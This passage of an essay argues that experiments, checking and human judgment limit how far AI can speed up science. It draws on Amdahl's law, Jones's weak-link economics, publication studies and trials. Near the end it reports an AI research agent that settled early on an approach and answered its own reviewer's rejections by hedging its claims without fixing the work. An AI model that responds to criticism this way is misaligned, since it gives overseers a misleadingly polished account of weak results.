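Developers of language models could postpone these problems for years because the web supplied more data almost free, and much of it already contained examples of the tasks people wanted done. Scientists have to pay for each new example, and prices vary enormously.

Materials researchers are the best placed to add training data, since they can compute new examples with DFT. By 2024, Meta had released more than 100 million such calculations, about a hundred times as many as Keane and colleagues used. However, a model trained on them also learns DFT's approximations, and someone still has to make the crystals it predicts. Weather researchers can simulate atmospheres that never existed, and Aurora's developers pretrained it on climate simulations along with historical data. The simulations add variety, but they also add errors. In cell biology, the missing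 examples are experiments in which researchers switch off a gene.

A small number of measurements of the protein being studied can improve predictions more than a large increase in model size. *Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution* (2026) compares mutation scores that use no laboratory data with predictors that learn from some of the measured variants of the same protein. The best score without such data had an average correlation of 0.60. Predictors reached 0.69 with 5 per cent of the variants and 0.83 with half of them. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single mutations, so 5 per cent means 285 measurements, which many laboratories could manage. In the ESM2 family, going from 650 million to 15 billion parameters made predictions worse.

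The model is still needed, because the predictor works from the model's internal description of each variant. The measurements add information about what the biologist wants the protein to do, which no database of natural sequences contains. A forecast about a field therefore depends less on the growth of compute than on how fast the field's laboratories, telescopes or weather stations can produce such measurements, and in most fields nobody has plotted that rate over time.

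## From capable models to faster science

Slow measurements are one kind of research bottleneck. Others include clinical trials, peer review and the time people need to decide what to study. Suppose that AI makes a share p of the work in a project s times as fast. That share now takes p/s of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − p, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if part of it has to run one step at a time.

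A ten-month biology project might consist of four months of reading, programming, analysis and writing, and six months of experiments, so p is 0.4. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 months, a speed-up of 1.56. If AI does the desk work instantly, the project still takes six months, a speed-up of 1.67. The second AI might need far more training compute than the first, but it would save the biologist only another 12 days.

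| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is twice as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

Amodei's prediction of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years is a tenfold speed-up, so AI would have to speed up more than 90 per cent of the work, and by a large factor. By the same formula, if AI sped up about 55 per cent of the work, a twelvefold gain for individual researchers would only double the overall speed, which is roughly the pattern at Anthropic.

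The formula describes how long one project takes, but a field can speed up by more than its individual projects do. A biologist waiting for cells to grow can use the time AI has saved to start a second project. The field then gets more results a year, although each takes almost as long as before. This works until the laboratory runs out of bench space, money or trial patients.

### Weak links

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. Charles Jones of Stanford calls the slow tasks weak links because they limit output however good the other tasks become. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very fast, so his argument doesn't require scaling to stop (Conversable Economist, *Growth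 effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), cites an estimate by Jones that output would rise by only 50 per cent even if machines did all cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of the economy. The speed-up formula gives the same ceiling, since 1/(1 − 1/3) is 1.5.

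*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds weak links into a model of growth in which machines gradually take over tasks in both research and production. New ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks, so growth accelerates, but slowly. If automation continues as it has across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

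The same model produced these two very different results, so its results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in which year, a step they describe as heroic. Economic growth is also an indirect measure of scientific progress, because a mathematical proof or a theory of the early universe may never affect it.

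The model depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The speed-up formula implicitly sets σ to zero, since every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. If tasks can partly replace one another, and researchers can move the time they save to the remaining work, the ceiling becomes

highest possible speed-up = (1/(1 − p))^(1/(1 − σ)).

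If p is 0.4, the ceiling is 1.67 when σ is 0, 2.8 when σ is 0.5 and about 13 when σ is 0.8. When σ is 1, there is no ceiling. In chemistry, a high σ would mean that calculations can often replace measurements. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is well below 1 and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but that estimate is for capital and labour in production, not for the tasks within a research project. The weak-link argument is therefore good evidence that ceilings exist, but a poor guide to how high they are in any particular science.

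The economist Daron Acemoglu expects even less. Agrawal and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.55 per cent and total output by at most 0.90 per cent over ten years. The estimate leaves out changes in the process of science, because Acemoglu considered large advances of that kind unlikely within ten years. He may well be right about output, since discoveries take years to reach factories and hospitals. But his estimate isn't evidence that science will change slowly, because he assumed that from the start. Other economists disagree with him even about ordinary work. Jones and Tonetti mention a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who made different choices about the data and found an effect on annual productivity growth at least seven times as large.

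### Better odds instead of saved time

Agrawal and colleagues see AI mainly as a guide through search spaces that are too large for people. A team with A existing ideas can combine them in 2ᴬ − 1 ways, so 30 ideas already give more than a billion combinations, and the team can look at very few of them. The chapter divides research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing candidates and testing them. In the search for a drug, the question might be how to block a faulty protein, and the idea a class of small molecules that could bind to it. The team then designs specific molecules and tests them in the laboratory. The productivity of the whole is the product of the four stages:

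ω = α × β × γ × δ

When output is modelled as the product of its stages, a tenfold improvement in any one stage raises total output tenfold. The speed-up formula always gives a smaller gain because it counts only the time that AI saves, while AI can also raise the chance that a stage succeeds. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 molecules a year and one in 1,000 works. It finds a useful molecule about once in ten years. If AI picks better candidates and one in 100 works, the laboratory finds about one a year without running tests any faster. The rise in the share of GNoME's candidate crystals that were stable was a gain of this kind, though it was measured by calculation rather than experiment.

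Improving the odds of success also has a limit, because no stage can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. In the chapter's model, the chance of finding a workable idea is 1 − e^(−βA). If that chance is now 10 per cent and AI makes β ten times as large, it rises to 65 per cent. A field whose experiments already work half the time can at most double its yield this way.

In this account, people still choose which part of the space to search and decide whether a find is good enough to pursue. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study by Ludwig and Mullainathan of how American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. A defendant's appearance predicted these decisions well, but nobody knew which features mattered. An algorithm altered mug shots to make release more likely, and people who compared the old and new pictures said the altered faces looked better groomed and fuller.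 A researcher might have thought of grooming, but probably would not have thought of full faces.

In the example, people and a machine divide the work well, but that division may not last. A current model that can read images could probably name the differences too. Agrawal and colleagues explicitly assume that human judgment will remain hard for AI to copy for roughly the next ten years, so their model can't show whether Jones's human weak links will remain.

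### Speeding up the slow steps

Optimists reply that AI will take over the limiting steps too. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much earlier than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the wider dispute to the economists' view that bottlenecks are a serious constraint.

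The ten-month biology project shows how much the slow steps matter.

| Change | Length of the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the desk work ten times as fast | 6.4 months | 1.6 |
| AI also chooses experiments so well that half as many are enough | 3.4 months | 2.9 |
| Robots also run the remaining experiments three times as fast | 1.4 months | 7.1 |

Robots and simulation can each speed up research in some fields but not in others. Robots can work at night and run many samples at once, which helps a chemist who has to try 500 recipes. They can't make cells divide faster or shorten a five-year study of patients. Someone also has to check what they make, as the dispute over A-Lab's supposedly new materials showed. Simulation can replace experiments where scientists know the equations and have enough computing power to solve them, as they often do for crystals and the atmosphere.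 Nobody has comparable equations for a whole cell, and models that learn cell behaviour from data have often done no better than simple averages.

Choosing better experiments looks like the most widely useful of the three, because it needs no new equipment and works even when each experiment stays slow. It helps less when researchers have to run many experiments regardless of how well they choose them. For example, a drug trial has to include enough patients to reveal rare side effects, however good the reasons for expecting the drug to work.

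Most of the speed-up from AI comes from automating the last steps. If AI makes each step it automates ten times as fast, extending it from 40 to 60 per cent of the work raises the overall speed-up from 1.6 to 2.2, while extending it from 80 to 100 per cent raises it from 3.6 to 10. Jones and his critics can therefore both expect small effects for some years, so modest results today do not refute either of them. Annual figures from each field on how long the experimental part of a project takes would be more informative. If experiments were getting shorter or fewer, the optimists' case would become much stronger.

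### More papers, and perhaps no more progress

Faster projects might also produce more papers without producing more progress. In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, on the measures they collect, stayed constant or slowed. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. The share of papers behind each year's Nobel prizes that were less than 20 years old fell from 90 per cent in 1970 to 50 per cent in 2015. Bloom and colleagues found that it takes ever more researchers to keep up the same rate of improvement in computer chips, crop yields and life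 expectancy.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that none of these measures is very good. One, which uses citations to find papers that disrupt their field, does not count the AlphaFold paper as disruptive. Most of the evidence also concerns progress per paper or per researcher, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it is less clear what has happened to total progress.

Agrawal and colleagues make a related point about Bloom's measure, which divides the percentage growth of knowledge by the number of researchers. Suppose ten researchers add 5 ideas a year to a stock of 100, and later 50 researchers add 50 ideas a year to a stock of 1,000. Knowledge grows by 5 per cent a year in both periods, so by Bloom's measure each researcher is only a fifth as productive as before. But each researcher now adds one idea a year, up from half an idea. The gap between papers and progress is probably real, but its size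 depends on how one measures progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the flood of papers is itself slowing progress. Scientists can read only so much, and in a crowded field most fall back on papers that are already famous, so unusual ideas get lost. Universities reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, which discourages risky work. AI makes papers easier to write but doesn't increase how much scientists can read, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to adding lanes to a road when the delay comes from a toll booth.

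Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year and its experts have time to check 800 carefully. If AI raises output to 1,500, the share that gets a careful check falls from 80 to 53 per cent, and readers have less reason to trust any given paper. The harm depends on whether AI also helps with checking. Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that use it to look for errors in published papers. But their own research gives reason for caution, since they have found mistakes in the use of machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Another review they cite, of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, found no clinically useful tools.

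They also worry that accurate predictions could lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' positions very well by adding more and more small circles to their orbits. The theory that replaced theirs was simpler, but at first it was not much more accurate. A neural network trained on the same observations would have given those astronomers good forecasts but no reason to put the Sun at the centre instead.

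### What publication records show

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for these effects in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of the papers (0.75 per cent) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers a year as those who don't and receive almost five times as many citations. Junior researchers who use AI lead their first project 1.37 years earlier than those who don't.

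The results look less good for the field as a whole. Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured how far the most distant paper lay from the centre of its batch. This distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many groups work on the same popular problem without building on one another's work. AI papers were concentrated in areas with a lot of data, and popularity and funding explained almost none of the concentration.

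The 4.63 per cent narrowing is a comparison of AI papers with other papers. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so the effect on science as a whole must still be small. Most of the AI papers used older methods such as support vector machines, not language models. The threefold difference in output may partly reflect who adopts AI, since ambitious scientists in well-funded groups probably do so earlier. The difference persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish cause. The link with data is the most useful finding for a forecaster. If AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data, they may pay less attention to questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data is scarce.

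*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best large study of how language models affect scientists' output. It analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, up to June 2024. The study detected AI-assisted writing from word choice in abstracts, then compared each scientist's output before and after their first AI-assisted paper with that of similar scientists who hadn't adopted AI. Output rose by 36 per cent on a repository that mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53 per cent on one for biology and by 60 per cent on one for the social sciences. It rose most for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, by up to 89 per cent, probably because writing in English had taken them the most time.

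These are large effects for the models of 2023 and 2024. If better writing tools were the whole explanation, then by the speed-up formula AI would have to have taken over at least 37 per cent of the work behind a social science paper, even if it did that part instantly. Some of the increase may come from papers with less in them, and some from the way AI use was detected. Someone who writes ten papers in a year gives the detector ten chances to find an AI-assisted one, so the apparent date of adoption may only mark the start of a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase.

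They also found that among papers written without AI, those with more complex language were more likely to pass peer review, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to. The same reversal appeared in the referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. Editors can therefore no longer use polished prose as a hint of careful work, and have to read more closely just as more papers arrive. This is direct evidence for the toll booth, though it concerns the screening of papers rather than the pace of discovery.

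Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who write with AI cite a wider range of work, including more books and slightly newer and less famous papers, whereas Hao and colleagues found a narrower range of topics. Both findings can be true, because a scientist can use a chatbot to read more widely and still choose a data-rich problem that suits machine learning. We don't yet know whether language models will widen or narrow the range of problems scientists choose.

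### Trials in the laboratory and in research

Unlike publication records, experiments can separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who use it and those who don't. Aidan Toner-Rodgers's well-known study of materials scientists has been withdrawn, so it can't provide this evidence.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the best language models as well as the internet, and 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central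 tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the other group (6.6 per cent) did so, which is far from a significant difference.

The failure to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit a modest benefit best and make a very large one unlikely.

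The details help explain the gap between test scores and results in the lab. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. For a DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences or materials, and novices could not tell they were wrong. An experienced biologist would catch many of these errors and might gain more from the models. The models are also more than a year old. Still, they had done better than experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, so the trial is a clear reason not to predict the speed of experimental work from such scores.

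AI research requires no physical lab work, which makes it a fairer test of judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. For each question, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded its papers as conference referees would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

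The agent did all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to crashing machines and hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. Its initial ideas were also close to the authors' own. But it tested them on small, hand-made datasets, gave them up after weak negative results and then defended what was left. In one run it planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

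The agent could also ask other AI systems to review its drafts. Its own reviewing program rejected every draft and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agent responded by qualifying its claims instead of changing its approach. A reliable AI reviewer could supply the reward for reinforcement learning on research itself, but nobody knows whether this one can recognise a good paper, because both of the agent's papers were bad.

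Two papers are a very small sample, and the referees, who had answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubted in their essay that AI would speed up science, are among the study's authors. But the team published its logs for one of the papers, and a second agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. The results fit Jones's account well, since AI did the fast part of the work almost without help and deciding what would count as an answer became the weak link. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models. If those models chose better experiments and started again when they needed to, that would be the most direct evidence so far that this weak link is getting stronger.

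### Which fields a scaling forecast fits

A forecast that starts from compute works best in fields where researchers need few physical experiments, can check results easily and don't wait long for other people's judgment.

| Field | Need for experiments | Checking a result | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | almost none | a computer can check a formal proof in hours | whether the statement is the right one and matters |
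| AI research | training runs on computers | hours to months, depending on the size of the run | which questions and results matter |
| Weather prediction | little, but the record grows slowly | the weather, within days | how far to trust warnings of rare events |
| Materials and chemistry | making and measuring each substance | quick by calculation, slow in the laboratory | whether a substance is new and useful |
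| Molecular biology | work with cells and animals | weeks to years | whether a result holds outside the laboratory |
| Medicine | trials with patients | years | safety, ethics and approval |

Mathematics fits best, and its record in 2026 is the strongest case of test scores translating into research. The check on a formal proof also serves as the training reward, so more compute improves the model on nearly the same task mathematicians care about. But if a computer produces hundreds of proofs in a week, mathematicians will need months to read them and may become the bottleneck.

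AI research comes next for work with a clear numerical target, such as making a training run cheaper. Kirgis and colleagues found that it fits less well for open questions. Its human review is also weak. They point out that two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If reviewers can't reliably recognise good papers, the field won't benefit fully from having more of them.

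Weather forecasters can check every forecast against the actual weather within days and use better forecasts immediately, but data is in short supply. Materials science has the opposite problem, because chemists can calculate new examples much faster than laboratories can make the substances.

Medicine fits worst, perhaps because of slow early research more than clinical trials, the usual explanation. Epoch AI's figures are 28 years before the first clinical trial and eight for trials and approval. Roughly added, they give about 36 years, of which trials and approval are less than a quarter. If AI made the first 28 years pass ten times as fast, a drug would take about 11 years, a speed-up of 3.3. If trials and approval kept their present length, the speed-up could never exceed 4.5. Most of the possible gain is therefore in the early work, but that is largely laboratory biology, which has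 to wait for cells, animals and funding for the next experiment. A thousandfold increase in training compute would shorten those years only as far as it helped biologists do fewer experiments or do them faster.
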